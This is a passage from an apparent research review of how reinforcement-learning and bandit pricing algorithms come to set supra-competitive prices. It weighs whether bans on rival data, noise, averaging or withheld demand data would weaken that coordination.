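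Luo and colleagues then asked whether a firm would choose to install such an agent. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and grouped the resulting strategies by how well each did with its training partner and against a rival playing the best reply to it. One group colluded little, another colluded but was easy to exploit, and a third colluded and was hard to exploit. Each seller chose a group and how fast its agent would keep learning. The researchers simulated pairings of agents that had not trained together and looked for combinations of choices where neither seller could do better by changing only its own.

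After 10,000 rounds, or about three months, if one of two sellers with equal costs installed a collusive but exploitable strategy that adapted quickly, the other could do no better than to install it too. Two agents using this strategy reached an index of about 0.70. In another equilibrium, the sellers chose at random among several collusive strategies and reached about 0.50. Agents that had trained together could exceed 0.80 with little or no further learning.

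These figures are the best answer so far to the objection about time, but they depend on conditions that real sellers may not meet. Coordination was weaker when the agents had only a month, or when their starting estimates were more pessimistic, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a belief that the rival is less likely to cooperate. It also declined when both sellers' costs fell from 1 to 0.8, which made undercutting more attractive.

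In Luo and colleagues' study, unequal costs had the biggest effect. With costs of 1 and 0.8, the lower-cost seller preferred a strategy that led to little collusion, and coordination did not last. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the index was still 0.76 when one seller's cost was half the other's. But that experiment gave both sellers the same algorithm and settings, which favoured coordination, whereas Luo and colleagues let each seller choose the ones that suited it.

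The public-information rule might also affect pretraining. Luo and colleagues trained their agents in markets with the same costs and product quality they would later face. A real seller would know its own costs but would have to estimate its rival's from public sources. If its estimate were poor, the strategy it learned in the simulator might not suit the real market. Nobody in these studies measured how accurate the estimate needs to be, so it is unclear whether hiding rivals' costs would seriously delay coordination or just lengthen the period of adjustment.

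### Faster and more capable learners

Q-learning is also a poor fit for markets with many sellers. With 15 prices and one round of memory, an agent in a five-seller market must learn more than 11 million estimates. Gautier, Ittoo and van Cleynenbreugel (2023), in *Pricing Algorithms Aren't Colluding, Yet*, thought this made coordination unlikely in the near future. They expected deep learning to help, but saw an obstacle in its many settings, which are difficult to choose.

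Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates used in Q-learning with a neural network. What an agent learns about a price of 1.70 can then also change its estimate for 1.74, so it does not have to try every combination separately. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that such agents learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning agents, but only in a subset of runs. It also notes that reinforcement learning is still a worse choice for these problems than methods that use an explicit model of the market, and that real firms may not learn by random trial and error.

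More capable software could also compete harder. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) in which more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning and did not collude. If the most profitable software is also competitive, firms seeking higher profits would gradually abandon software that coordinates.

Luo and colleagues' results for another learning method, UCB, show how this could happen. UCB chooses the price with the highest sum of past average profit and a bonus for prices it has seldom tried. Their version also used the last prices both sellers had charged. Pairs of UCB agents coordinated even more than pairs of Q-learning agents. But the UCB agents' strategies were easy to exploit, and a Q-learning agent that began with random estimates was the best reply to most of them. Experiments in which every seller uses the same method can therefore make coordination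 look more stable than it would be if firms could switch methods.

### Which learners the evidence covers

The evidence of coordination is strongest for Q-learning agents that face the same few rivals for a long time in a market where customers pay the posted price. Several teams have found high prices under these conditions, whether sellers set prices simultaneously, in turn or at random times. Such agents can coordinate using public prices alone, so a rule that removed only private data would not stop them.

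The evidence on agents that arrive with a trained strategy is promising but narrower. One study found that they can coordinate within about three months if the sellers have similar costs and choose compatible software, but that coordination broke down when costs differed by a fifth. Results for deep learning agents are mixed and seem to depend on the method. None of these experiments used a firm's actual pricing software, and none compared posted prices alone with posted prices plus private data, so they cannot show how much private data might increase coordination.

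It is also unclear how much of the coordination depends on seeing rivals' prices. If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall when agents can't see what their rivals charge. But if the agents have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, they may charge just as much without that information.

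## Whether agents coordinate when they see no rival prices

A complete ban on rival data, public as well as private, would make reward-punishment schemes much harder to run. But agents' prices might still move together by accident, or each agent might price as if it were the only seller. Not knowing rivals' prices contributes to both problems, so a complete ban could fail even if every seller obeyed it.

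### How agents fall into step

Stateless agents can drift into high prices when their estimates of the low price's value fall together. The payoff table also shows how they return to high prices after a price cut. Suppose the agents of sellers A and B see only their own profits, care only about the current round and have a learning rate of 0.1. Both have been charging the high price, which they value at 10, and they value the low price at 9.5.

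Now A's agent happens to try the low price. It earns 15, so its estimate for low rises to 10.05 and overtakes its estimate for high. B's agent charged high in that round and earned 2, so its estimate for high falls to 9.2, below its estimate for low. Both agents therefore charge low in the next round and earn 6 each, which lowers their estimates for low to 9.65 and 9.15. Neither agent charged high in that round, so their estimates for high are still 10 and 9.2. These are again higher than their estimates for low, so both agents return to the high price in the following round.

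The agents do not always return to the high price together, and when they don't, they may spend longer at low prices. But as long as the low-price phases are short, neither agent has much chance to learn how little the high price earns when the rival's price is low, so each values the high price at what it earns when both charge it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" and study it in a game where two players each have 2 dollars. They can put the money into a pool, which is multiplied by a factor g and then split equally. If g is 1.8, both get 3.60 by investing, and a player who keeps its money while the other invests gets 3.80. Keeping the money is always the better choice in a single round. Yet in simulations where Q-learning agents chose at random 10 percent of the time, they cooperated most of the time when g was high, with short, irregular spells of keeping their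 money.

More random choices would make the agents' estimates more accurate, but they might need a great many. For agents that start with the same estimates and learn in very small steps, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling is impossible once the share of random choices reaches 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 67 percent when g is 1.8. Applying the same method to the payoff table gives a threshold of about 27 percent. With 10 percent random choices, the method predicts that A and B can settle into preferring the high price about 92 percent of the time. Agents that start with different estimates behave chaotically, although in the simulations they cooperated about as often as the formula predicts.

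An outside observer would find this hard to distinguish from a cartel. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that the outcomes resemble those of a punishment scheme with imperfect monitoring, such as Green and Porter's. But these agents have no memory of past prices and no way to retaliate.

### Learning about prices that were not charged

The cycle depends on each agent learning only about the price it has just charged. It stops if each agent also works out, after every round, what the price it didn't charge would have earned against the same rival price. Both agents again start at the high price, with estimates of 10 for high and 9.5 for low. They earn 10 and calculate that low would have earned 15, so their estimates for low rise to 10.05 and they switch. They then earn 6 and calculate that high would have earned 2. The estimate for low falls to 9.65, but this time the estimate for high falls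 too, to 9.2. After another round, low is at 9.28 and high is at 8.48. The agents never go back to the high price, because the estimate for low stays above the estimate for high as they fall to 6 and 2.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove a general version of this. An agent will learn the dominant action in any game that has one if it updates all its actions at the same speed and its rivals occasionally keep trying all of theirs.

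*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) tests how much this matters for prices. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to make. Customers buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 10, so the monopoly price is 10. The agents choose from 100 prices and maximize only current profit. The gaps between the available prices create two competitive prices, 2.03 and 2.13.

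| What the agent updates after each round | Does it need the rival's price? | Final prices in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | No | Median 8.34, lowest 5.06 |
| Every price, using the rival's price and the true demand | Yes | 2.13 in every run |
| Every price, knowing only that sales do not rise with price | No | 2.03 to 3.84 |

In the first row, each agent starts with profit estimates higher than anything it could earn. It tries one price after another, and each earns less than estimated. It stops when it happens to match its rival at a price that earns more than its current estimate for any other price. That price can be far above cost. The agents in the second row reached the competitive price after about 105 rounds, while those in the first row took up to 4,600 rounds to settle.

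The second row suggests that a ban on rival data could do harm. An agent that knows its rival charged 8 can work out what it would have earned at 7.90, and a ban would take that knowledge away. But the third row shows that software can do nearly as well without rival data. If a seller sold ten units at a price of 5, it can assume it would have sold no more than ten at 6 and no fewer than ten at 4. Asker and colleagues used this assumption alone to correct estimates that were obviously too high or too low. The correction helped less in a market where the products differed.

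Seeing rivals' prices made little difference for the simplest agents, which updated only the price they had charged. Choosing from a shorter list of 25 prices, these agents reached a median of 8.34 when they saw nothing and 8.75 when they could condition on both sellers' last prices. Hiding rivals' prices from such agents would do very little for buyers.

Adding sellers and having agents make more random choices both lowered prices further. With three sellers, the median price fell to 2.84, although 71.5 percent of runs still ended above the competitive price. With ten sellers, almost none did. Random choices had to be frequent to lower prices. When 10 percent of choices were still random after 10,000 rounds, the median price was 6.27, and even at 40 percent it was 4.15. Conjeaud and colleagues found that coordination between stateless agents also fades when sellers update their prices at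 different times.

The same problem can affect agents that bid. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model of online advertising auctions, coupled agents can learn to divide the keywords between them instead of competing for each one. The coupling disappears and competition returns if the auctioneer gives bidders enough feedback about the market to help them learn.

### Agents that match without meaning to

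*The Illusion of Collusion*, by Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, studies bandit algorithms, which are even simpler learners. A bandit algorithm records the rewards from each action and balances trying uncertain actions against repeating the best one. It doesn't track the state of its environment, and in this study it has no information that a rival exists.

Douglas and colleagues trace the results to synchronicity, their term for how often the other agent makes the same choice in the same round. Under the payoff table, if B charges high with probability h whatever A does, A earns an average of 2 + 8h from the high price and 6 + 9h from the low one, which is more for every h. If B instead happens to match A's choice 80 percent of the time, A's high price earns an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and its low price earns 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 7.8. An agent that relies on its own records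 will then prefer the high price.

How often the agents choose the same price depends on how random their choices are. Two copies of a bandit algorithm that makes no random choices always end up charging the high price almost all the time. In UCB, for example, which gives a bonus to seldom-tried prices, each agent tries each price once in the first two rounds. Both agents record 10 for high and 6 for low if they try the prices in the same order, or 2 for high and 15 for low if they try them in opposite orders. Their records are identical in either case, so they make the same choice in every later round. The high price then always earns 10 and the low price 6, so the agents try the low price more and more rarely.

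When bandit agents choose at random at a constant rate, they never keep coordinating in the long run. When that rate falls toward zero, whether they coordinate depends on what happened early on. Small differences between agents, such as how they break ties, may not be enough to prevent coordination.

A firm also has an ordinary commercial reason to prefer the riskier methods. An agent that never stops choosing at random keeps charging prices it has already found to be worse, while the other methods eventually find the best action if conditions stay fixed. A manager could choose one of these riskier methods without thinking about competitors. Douglas and colleagues note that much of the circumstantial evidence courts use to infer an agreement would be missing, and conclude that barring algorithms from reacting to competitors' prices may not prevent collusion.

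Their result for constant randomness seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose agents also keep making random choices indefinitely but stay coupled. The difference probably comes from how the agents weight past profits. The bandit agents weight all rounds equally, so after many rounds a short run of luck barely changes their estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents use a fixed learning rate, which gives recent rounds more weight, so a few bad rounds can sharply shift both agents' estimates at once. Asker and colleagues' agents also used a fixed learning rate, and random choices helped only partly in their experiments.

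### Mistaking a shared market for a monopoly

The agents discussed so far learn about each price separately. Oblivious sellers instead fit a demand curve to their own prices and sales, without rivals' prices, and choose the best price on that curve. People who work on revenue management had conjectured that such a model might still account for competition, because the sales data come from a competitive market.

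Hiding rivals' prices from agents might not prevent them from coordinating. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) shows that two sellers whose pricing models ignore competition can settle at the competitive price, below it or above it, depending on how they start. For each target price, Cooper and colleagues constructed a short opening history after which prices stayed at that level. Their result establishes which prices can last, but not which ones sellers are likely to reach.

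Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, explain how ordinary price experiments could lead sellers to the high ones. In their main example, a seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells

0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q

and has no costs. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. When both sellers charge 0.40, each sells 0.36 and earns 0.144.

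Suppose seller A tries 0.50. If B stays at 0.40, A's sales fall to 0.27 and its profit to 0.135, so A learns that the increase was a mistake. If B happens to try 0.50 in the same round, A's sales fall only to 0.33 and its profit rises to 0.165. A doesn't know that B also raised its price, so it concludes that its customers hardly mind paying more.

In general, suppose B's price tends to move by r when A's price moves by 1. A then estimates that it loses 0.9 − 0.6r sales for each unit it adds to its price, instead of 0.9. If both sellers make the same error and choose the best price on their estimated demand curves, they settle at a price of 0.48/(1.2 − 0.6r).

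| How far the rival's price moves with the seller's own (r) | Sales the seller thinks it loses per unit of price | Price both sellers settle on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.80 |

If the sellers' price experiments are unrelated, they find the competitive price even though their model is wrong. If the experiments coincide perfectly, they charge the monopoly price. If one seller tends to raise its price when the other lowers its own, they charge less than the competitive price, which benefits buyers.

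Independent sellers' experiments might coincide because their algorithms respond in the same way to similar results. Hansen and colleagues simulated two sellers for two million rounds, each using a version of UCB to choose among 91 prices, and varied the random noise in profits. The median final price was 0.47 with noise of up to 10 either way, 0.64 with noise of up to 1, and 0.75 with noise of up to 0.1. The two sellers' final prices were within a cent of each other in 3 percent of the runs with the most noise and 69 percent of those with the least.

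Noise keeps prices down because it gives the sellers different luck. One has a good round at 0.50 while the other has a bad one, so they then test different prices at different times. But this takes a lot of noise. Even in the least noisy setting, the noise could add or remove about 70 percent of a seller's competitive profit in a single round.

Deliberate randomness worked better. Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with an algorithm that charged a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise charged the price with the best average profit so far. The median price was then 0.41 or 0.42 at every level of noise. This algorithm averages profits over its whole history, as did the bandit agents that stopped coordinating. Requiring independent random price tests might therefore work for this kind of software, though not for agents with a fixed learning rate.

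Another of their simulations shows how a visible price can cause the same error. One seller used UCB and the other copied its price immediately, so the UCB seller's experiments always coincided with its rival's. The median price was between 0.65 and 0.80, about what a monopolist using the same algorithm charged. Copying requires seeing the other seller's price, so a ban on rival data would prevent this case but not accidental matching.

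The evidence that this happens in real shops is only suggestive. Hansen and colleagues looked at prices for 830 popular products on Amazon in 2014 and 2015. For many products, the top two sellers' prices were either almost unrelated or moved almost exactly together. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, these two prices moved together more and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. That fits the theory, but they could not see the sellers' algorithms, sales or costs, and they do not claim their mechanism was the only cause.

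### Sellers that use rivals' prices to learn demand

If leaving out rivals' prices can raise profits, sellers might want to do it on purpose. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, ask whether this would be profitable. They compare oblivious sellers, who leave out rivals' prices, with "informed" sellers, who estimate demand from their own prices and sales, plus every rival's price, but do not see rivals' sales. Informed sellers therefore have the kind of rival data that the public-information rule allows where prices are posted, while oblivious sellers are in the position of sellers under a complete ban on rival data.

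Both kinds of seller otherwise work the same way. After each round, a seller fits a straight demand line to its data, finds the price that would maximize its revenue in the next round, and adds a small random change so that it keeps learning. An informed seller also predicts its rivals' next prices from their past averages. Demand is linear and noisy.

The usual advice to a monopolist is to experiment less and less as it learns. Wu and Zeevi prove that when oblivious sellers do this, their average prices settle at a random level, which depends on how the sellers' prices happened to move together along the way (r in the previous table). In one of their simulated markets, the competitive price is about 1.56 and the monopoly price about 2.08. When both sellers reduced their experiments on the same schedule, most runs ended above the competitive price, and some came close to the monopoly price.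 When one seller kept experimenting much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level.

A seller that experiments more than its rivals has an advantage. Its price changes are large compared with theirs, so theirs barely distort its estimates and it learns its best response. The others generally keep making the same error and losing revenue. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller will therefore try to experiment more than the others, until all of them settle into making random price changes of a constant size indefinitely.

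Wu and Zeevi prove that sellers' prices, apart from the random changes, converge to the competitive price if the sellers experiment enough relative to how strongly rivals' prices affect demand. The proof needs a strict condition, but prices also converged in 18 simulated settings that violated it by a wide margin, with three to ten sellers in each.

But permanent experiments reduce revenue. In the market with a competitive price of 1.56, a seller that keeps randomly raising or lowering its price by up to 0.30 loses about 1.2 percent of its revenue. Informed sellers avoid most of this loss because they can separate the effect of their own price from that of their rivals' prices, so they can experiment less over time and still converge to the competitive price. When informed and oblivious sellers share a market, the informed ones earn the competitive revenue in the long run and the oblivious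 ones earn less. Using rivals' prices is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, and Wu and Zeevi expect every seller to eventually do so.

If this is right, a complete ban would force sellers to use the worse method. Some might keep experimenting forever, and others might stop early and get stuck at a price that depends on luck. Seeing public prices would give them an easier and more reliable way to find the competitive price. This is the best argument in this literature for allowing agents to see posted prices.

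This result depends on oblivious sellers experimenting forever, though. Wu and Zeevi assume this in their comparison because they expect sellers to race to experiment, but sellers would often earn more than the competitive revenue if they reduced their experiments at the same pace. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), by contrast, considers firms that choose how often their own stateless agents make random choices in the game Banchio and Mantegazza studied. It finds that the firms end up with rates that lead to collusion. Both results can be correct because they come from different kinds of learner. Together they suggest that firms' incentives to experiment matter as much as the data they can see.

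### When sellers look further ahead

Wu and Zeevi's sellers also choose the price that will bring in the most revenue in the next round, ignoring how rivals may respond later. An informed seller reacts only to its rivals' average past prices, so it cannot punish a recent cut. In this model, rivals' prices can only help sellers estimate demand. But an agent that values future profit can also use those prices to learn that undercutting leads to lower profits later.

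In experiments by Asker and colleagues, agents that updated every price, using the rival's price and the true demand, all reached a price of 2.13 when they cared only about current profit. When agents of this type were given a discount factor of 0.95, a list of 25 prices and a state containing both sellers' last prices, the median price rose to 6.25, although the highest competitive price on the new list was about 2.5. With three sellers, the median was 3.34.

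Agents that updated their estimate only for the price they had charged set even higher prices under the same conditions, with a median of 10 for two sellers and 9.17 for three. Agents that could work out what other prices would have earned still charged less, but their prices were no longer competitive. Hiding rivals' prices from far-sighted agents would make it harder for them to punish price cuts, but also harder to work out what other prices would have earned.

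## Whether giving agents less information weakens coordination

Agents can punish price cuts if they see every rival price, but may misjudge their own demand if they see none. One compromise is to let agents use data about rivals only if it has been delayed, averaged or blurred. This would be stricter than the public-information rule for posted prices, but could be looser for private data, because a software supplier could keep pooling its customers' figures as long as the results were vague enough.

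### Adding noise on purpose

In *Too Noisy to Collude?*, Zhang (2025) proposes that regulators require random errors in the pooled market data that pricing software uses. The idea comes from differential privacy, which adds errors to a dataset so that nobody can recover one person's record, while the totals stay roughly right.

In Zhang's model, two sellers know each other's prices but not each other's demand, and a shared algorithm gives each an estimate of the other's demand. For example, suppose a seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 100 − p + 0.5r units, which cost nothing to make. The competitive price is 66.67. Each seller knows its own figure of 100 but has to estimate its rival's. If A's estimate is 30 too high, A expects B to charge more than it will and charges 70.67. If B's estimate is 30 too low, B charges 62.67.

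Zhang then assumes that both sellers move toward the higher of these two prices, closing a fixed share of the gap each round. If that share is a tenth, B's price is within 0.50 of A's after 27 rounds. Doubling the errors doubles the initial gap, and B then needs 33 rounds. Zhang's main result is that noise delays convergence in this way, but the added delay here is only six rounds, or six hours for software that reprices every hour.

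The model assumes that the sellers converge whatever the noise, so it can't show that noise prevents coordination. It even implies that noise raises the final price. Two identical sellers with perfect data would both start at 66.67 and stay there. With the errors above, they converge on 70.67, and with errors twice as large, they converge on 74.67. Other errors would give other prices, but the higher of two noisy prices rises on average as the noise grows.

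Too much noise would also hurt non-coordinating sellers and their customers, so Zhang calculates an upper limit. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 5 percent chance that buyers' surplus (what they would be willing to pay minus what they paid) falls by more than 5 percent. In the example, the average error could then be only about 2.8 on a figure of 100. The two prices would typically start about 0.6 apart, so there would be almost no convergence for the noise to delay.

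Sellers could also remove much of the noise by asking repeatedly, because the average of 100 independent readings has about a tenth of the error of one reading. Zhang correctly replies that some error always remains, but the supplier would probably still have to limit requests or return the same blurred figure each time.

In an article for general readers, Zhang goes further and suggests blurring prices, so that an algorithm reads a rival's price of $5 as $5.20 or $4.80. Zhang calls this a heuristic, not a finished policy. It could work if a regulator controlled the only source of the data, but not for an online shop, because an agent could read the exact price on the shop's page. The theory of noisy monitoring offers a better argument for blurring. It holds that even very patient sellers cannot keep prices high once false alarms about rivals cutting prices are common enough.

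### What an average hides

Averaging has more direct support from experiments in which Conjeaud and colleagues let two Q-learning agents reprice at random times. Each agent has its own clock, and whenever one reprices, the other also does with probability q. They always reprice together at q = 1 and almost never do at q = 0. Depending on the version of the experiment, each agent sees no information about its rival, the rival's average price since the agent's own last update, or the rival's current price.

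As q fell, the agents that saw nothing coordinated less, until their profits were about as low as under competition. This was the clearest result, with 100 runs for each combination of q and the rate of random choices.

Stateless agents need to reprice at the same time to coordinate on high prices, because an agent that switches to the high price alone earns little and soon switches back. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by having two such agents reprice simultaneously 100,000 times, then making them reprice at different times. Before the change, the agents alternated between high and low prices. Afterward, they could not return to high prices together and ended up charging low prices most of the time.

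When q = 1, the rival's average price and current price are the same, because the rival has not changed its price since the agent's last update. They differ only when the agents reprice separately. Suppose that, since the agent's last update, the rival charged 1.90 for the first half of the time and then cut its price to 1.50. An agent that sees the current price sees 1.50 and can respond to the cut, but one that sees the average sees 1.70. It would see the same average if the rival had charged 1.70 throughout, or had started at 1.50 and raised its price to 1.90 halfway through.

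Agents that saw their rival's current price coordinated even at q = 0, whereas showing agents only the average of the rival's prices since their last update stopped them from coordinating unless q was high. This averaging removed little information, because with independent clocks of equal speed, about half the time the rival has not repriced since the agent's last update, and the average is then its exact current price.

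Conjeaud and colleagues also looked for reward-punishment schemes. They forced trained agents to cut their prices, recorded the next 30 updates, and did the same with barely trained agents. They then used a clustering program to sort the unlabelled responses into two groups. It consistently separated out the trained agents that saw current prices, because these agents shared a pattern of punishing a cut and then returning to high prices. At low q, the responses of trained agents that saw averages were hard to distinguish from those of barely trained agents.

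These experiments had only 10 runs per setting, compared with 1,000 in Calvano and colleagues' study. The difference in results between showing agents current prices and showing them average prices is large enough to be believable, but 10 runs are too few to establish how high q must be before agents that see averages start to coordinate.

A bigger concern is that buyers would still pay more than the competitive price. At low q, the agents that saw averages had a collusion index barely above that of agents that choose prices at random. Random choice gives an index of roughly 0.4, because most of the prices on the agents' list are above the competitive price. Averaging seems to have stopped the agents from punishing price cuts without making them compete.

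Conjeaud and colleagues recommend that platforms able to control what data pricing software receives give it time-averaged prices instead of current ones. They also suggest that randomizing the timing of updates could help. The two measures are connected because one interpretation they give of q is how reliably a seller's software detects a rival's new price and immediately reprices. Software that tracks live prices therefore gets more information about what its rival does and is also more likely to change its price at the same time.

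### When a cartel does better not knowing

Less information could also help sellers coordinate, because a cartel member can use information both to detect a rival's cheating and to work out when its own cheating would be most profitable.

Rotemberg and Saloner analysed the second use in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986). Wang and Ye apply that analysis to a market where two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make. The seller with the lower price gets all the customers, and the sellers split them if their prices are the same. Total sales at price p are 10 − p in a boom and 6 − p in a slump, and booms and slumps are equally likely in each period.

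If the sellers know the state of demand, they maximize their joint profit by charging 5 in a boom and 3 in a slump. Their joint profit is then 25 or 9, for an average of 17. If they don't know it, the best they can do is charge 4 all the time, for an average of 16.

A seller that undercuts the other very slightly takes the whole joint profit for one period, after which competition reduces both sellers' profits to zero. A seller that knows demand is booming would gain 12.5 now and lose an average of 8.5 in each later period, so it avoids undercutting only if δ is at least 0.595. A seller that doesn't know the state of demand expects to gain 8 now and lose 8 in each later period, so it avoids undercutting whenever δ is at least 0.5.

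If δ is 0.55, informed sellers cannot sustain a price of 5 in booms. The highest price they can sustain then is about 1.71, which is lower than the 3 they charge in slumps. Their average joint profit is 11.6, compared with the 16 they would earn if they knew nothing about demand.

A third party that observes demand could help them even more by reporting it truthfully only some of the time. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026) that, with demand of this kind, the best policy for a cartel is "upper censorship", which reveals low demand truthfully but lumps high levels of demand together. With only two levels, the third party reports every boom as a boom and some slumps as booms too. If δ is 0.55, this works best for the cartel when it misreports about 34 percent of slumps. Sellers told of a boom then expect somewhat weaker demand than in a true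 boom. They charge about 4.49, and neither gains by undercutting.

| What the sellers learn about demand | Average joint profit if δ = 0.55 | Average joint profit if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.0 | 16 |
| The truth | 11.6 | 17 |
| Every boom, with the best share of slumps misreported as booms | 16.5 | 17 (the best share is zero) |

In an earlier paper, *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Sugaya and Wolitzky applied similar reasoning to what cartel members know about one another. Some real cartels kept their members' individual figures private, although economists usually expect cartels to want openness. The paper shows that privacy can raise profits when each firm is supposed to stay in its home market, because a firm that knows less about the other markets is less able to choose a good time to enter them.

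A rule that hides rivals' private data could therefore help a cartel in theory. In the example, though, sellers earn more without demand data only when δ is below about 0.59. Sellers that reprice every day or every hour normally have a δ much closer to 1, so the theory predicts that losing demand data would lower their profits slightly, from 17 to 16.

### Withholding demand data from learning agents

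Wang and Ye tested these predictions by replacing the sellers with Q-learning agents. The agents chose from 11 prices between 0 and 5 and always saw both sellers' last prices. The researchers varied only what a third party revealed about demand. They ran 1,000 sessions for each value of δ from 0.50 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01.

The effect on the agents' profits was the opposite of what the theory predicts. Patient agents earned more when the third party revealed nothing than when it revealed the truth, while impatient agents earned more when it revealed the truth. The researchers found the same reversal in a market with differentiated products, like the one Calvano and colleagues used.

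Upper censorship raised profits, as the theory predicts. For every δ, at least one of the nine levels of misreporting that Wang and Ye tried earned the agents more than truthful reporting did. But the best level again contradicted the theory, because the more patient agents did better with more false reports of booms, when the theory predicts they should need fewer.

Of the experiments on information, this one is closest to the public-information rule. The agents can see rivals' posted prices throughout, as they could under the rule, and lose only the information provided by an intermediary that knows more than they do. If a supplier estimates demand by pooling competing landlords' private records, the rule would deny the landlords' agents that estimate but still let them use advertised rents. Wang and Ye conclude that bans on nonpublic competitor data might strengthen coordination between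 patient agents.

However, the experiment leaves out the main reason for the rule. Customers in this market pay the posted price, so there are no secret discounts for private data to expose. The third party's information covers demand in the whole market, not what a particular rival has done. The rule would also still allow demand forecasts based on public information. The result is a warning about one type of private data and does not apply to reports of signed rents.

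Higher profits also do not prove that buyers are worse off. Suppose the two sellers charge 4 in every period, for an average joint profit of 16 and an average buyers' surplus of 10. If they learn when demand is low and cut their price to 3 in slumps only, profit rises to 16.5 and buyers' surplus rises to 11.25, because 4 was above the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit in a slump. If they also raise their price to 5 in booms, profit rises to 17 but buyers' surplus falls to 8.5, below the original 10.

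The competitive price in Wang and Ye's main market is zero, so any profit there comes from pricing above it. But because the paper compares information rules only by profit, it does not establish which rule costs buyers most.

It is also unclear why the reversal happens. One possible factor is that extra information gives agents more to learn. An agent without demand data has 121 states to learn about, while an agent that knows current and past demand has 484, so it tries each price in each state only about a quarter as often before its random exploration fades out. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, more exploration mostly led to higher prices. That might explain why patient agents did better without the data, but not why impatient agents did worse. Wang and Ye point out that Ye's earlier experiments produced a similar reversal when agents that could see demand swings were compared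 with agents in a market with constant demand, so the reversal is probably not specific to one experimental design.

### Noise that changes how agents coordinate

Learning agents can also coordinate in different ways depending on how much noise there is. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied this in a simulated financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Two Q-learning agents trade an asset whose true value they know. Large trades move the price against them, so their combined profit is higher if both trade cautiously, just as two producers earn more if both limit their output. But each agent gains in the short run by trading aggressively.

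The agents cannot see each other's trades. They see the last market price, which also reflects random orders from other investors (noise traders). They can compare that price with what the asset turned out to be worth, but they remember only one period.

The agents learned a scheme much like Green and Porter's when there were few random orders and enough other investors who responded to the price rather than to news about the asset. Both agents traded cautiously as long as the last price had moved only moderately in response to the asset's value. After a large move, which suggested that someone had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively for a while and then became cautious again.

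This scheme failed when there were more random orders, because the agents could no longer tell an aggressive rival from a burst of random orders. But across a wide range of these noisy markets, the agents still earned more than the competitive profit, for a different reason.

Suppose aggressive trading is really worth 10 to an agent and cautious trading is worth 8. If a lucky run raises the agent's estimate for aggressive trading to 13, the agent keeps trading aggressively, and further experience brings the estimate back down to 10. If an unlucky run lowers the estimate to 7, the agent switches to cautious trading and rarely tries the aggressive strategy again, so the underestimate persists. Large trades are more exposed to random orders, so agents are more likely to abandon aggressive trading by mistake, and when both agents do, both earn more.

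Dou and colleagues call coordination that depends on punishment "artificial intelligence" and coordination that comes from mistaken estimates "artificial stupidity". Reducing the noise strengthens the first but weakens the second. The agents' patience matters mainly for coordination that depends on punishment. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues found that profits from mistaken estimates increased when agents gave more weight to recent results, because a single unlucky run then distorts the estimates more.

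A regulator should be careful about applying this result to blurred prices, because the random orders make the market price a worse signal of what the rival did and also make the agent's own profits less predictable. The mistaken estimates come from the unpredictable profits. Blurring an agent's view of a rival's price would weaken the signal without making the agent's own sales more random, so it might disrupt punishment without encouraging these mistakes. Dou and colleagues did not test the effect of weakening the signal alone.

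Noise in profits can also lower prices, as it did for Hansen and colleagues' independent sellers. The sellers' main algorithm kept returning to rarely tried prices, so it was less likely to abandon a good price permanently after a few bad results. The effect of noise therefore depends on the learning method, which a regulator may not know.

The trading agents also needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, so a firm would have to train them in a simulator. In this market, other investors bear the losses from coordination and get less informative prices about what assets are worth. The experiment is better evidence about how learning agents respond to noise than about what shoppers or tenants would pay.

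### Which information to withhold

Hiding the timing of a rival's price changes has the best support of the restrictions researchers have tested. An agent that sees only an average price cannot tell whether a price cut has just begun or is over, and in Conjeaud and colleagues' experiments this was enough to disrupt punishment. But their agents saw one average at a time, and agents that stored a series of averages might learn to work out when a cut had happened. Dou and colleagues found that agents with longer histories of market data coordinated more through punishment.

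These experiments did not test delaying prices without averaging them. An agent that gets every price a week late still learns exactly what its rival charged and when, and in theory patient sellers can punish a price cut a week later. Late data would also remain useful for estimating demand, the main benefit Wu and Zeevi found in letting sellers see rivals' prices. So a delay would preserve more of the benefit of public prices than averaging would, but it would probably do less to prevent coordination.

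Hiding sellers' identities prevents rivals from telling who cut prices, but the evidence on how this affects coordination is only theoretical. Experiments with two agents cannot measure the effect, because each agent knows that any cut it didn't make came from its only rival. Averaging across sellers also hides nothing when there are only two, but averaging over time conceals some information regardless of the number of sellers.

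Reducing precision is harder to recommend as a general rule, because a small error still lets patient sellers detect price cuts and a large one disrupts ordinary pricing. The case for withholding demand data just to prevent coordination is even weaker, since patient learning agents earned more without those data. A regulator might still forbid suppliers from pooling private records that reveal secret discounts, but it should not assume that hiding everything else in those records will lower prices.

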